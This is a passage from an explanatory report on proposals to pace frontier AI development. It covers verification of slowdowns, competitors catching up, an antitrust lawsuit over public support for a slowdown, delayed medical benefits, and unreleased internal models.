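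This objection applies more to ending a slowdown than to starting one. An evaluator can check that a company spent 20% of its computing power on capabilities research, or that it left a model's weights unchanged for three months. Confirming that the company has done enough to move on is much harder. Amodei wants evaluators to confirm that companies have taken adequate time, and Pachocki wants progress to wait for a milestone in monitoring, but both conditions need a standard that doesn't yet exist.

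Cotra doesn't oppose slowing down, and says companies should keep doing so on their own when safety requires it. People could use the evidence she wants published to develop shared standards, and producing that evidence would be a good use of the time gained from a slowdown.

### Competitors that don't slow down

If a leading company is L points ahead and grows at a rate g, while a competitor grows at a faster rate r, the competitor catches up after

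L/(r − g) years.

If a company with an 8-point lead cut its growth from 29 to 14.5 points a year while its competitor continued at 29, the competitor would catch up in less than seven months. The most capable model would then belong to a company that had not slowed down.

This is the main argument for the second and third steps of Amodei's plan. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Amodei answers the worry about China by arguing that the United States has other ways to restrain Chinese developers and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the country can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. If a lead of a few months matters little, slowing down does less harm than many people fear.

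Dave Karpf objects in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that companies can't be trusted to restrain themselves, and points out that Anthropic was leading the race when Amodei wrote. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing, and that bank supervisors are effective only because governments can impose serious penalties. The November proposal for legislation partly answers this. Until a law passes, though, evaluators can report a broken promise but can't punish it.

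### Antitrust law and the September lawsuit

Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back better products, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably to Amodei's first essay. On 18 September, within a week of the essay's publication, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

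Public support for an idea is fairly weak evidence of an agreement. A signed limit on training, such as Pachocki's common limits, would probably carry more legal risk. Amodei asked the US government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse and propose a way to structure the talks until the government takes the lead.

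Some forms of slowing down avoid most of the problem. A company can freeze or hold back its own models without consulting anyone, and a legal limit would not depend on an agreement between competitors. Publishing evidence, as Cotra calls for, also helps because companies find it legally difficult to share detailed information in private.

### Benefits that arrive later

Slower progress could also delay medical and scientific advances, and even a year's delay could be fatal for someone who is ill now. Amodei takes this cost seriously. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years.

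But pacing would still allow rapid progress. If time horizons doubled every 262 days instead of every 131, they would grow about 2.6-fold a year instead of 6.9-fold. Customers could also keep using existing models, and Dean and Larsen's scheme would leave about half of a company's computing power for that use. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, distinguishes pacing from a pause because governments could speed development up again when they were comfortable with security. He also warns that nobody has settled what pacing means in practice, which makes its benefits and drawbacks hard to estimate.

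### Models that stay inside the company

Delaying a release doesn't stop a company's own staff from using the model. Kaplan's charts include three unreleased Anthropic models, from August, September and November. The November one scores well above Fable 5.2, the company's strongest public model, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Companies could obey a rule that covered only public releases while the gap between their internal and public models grew. Their internal models could also help build stronger ones.

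Limits on training or on internal use would address this directly. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Pacing 2.0* that Anthropic already runs a 14-day version of Amodei's speed limit internally. If the limit gives evaluators two weeks with each new model before staff use it to build the next, METR would have just enough time to measure the model's time horizon. But even the lightest audit that Brundage and colleagues describe could take more than two weeks.
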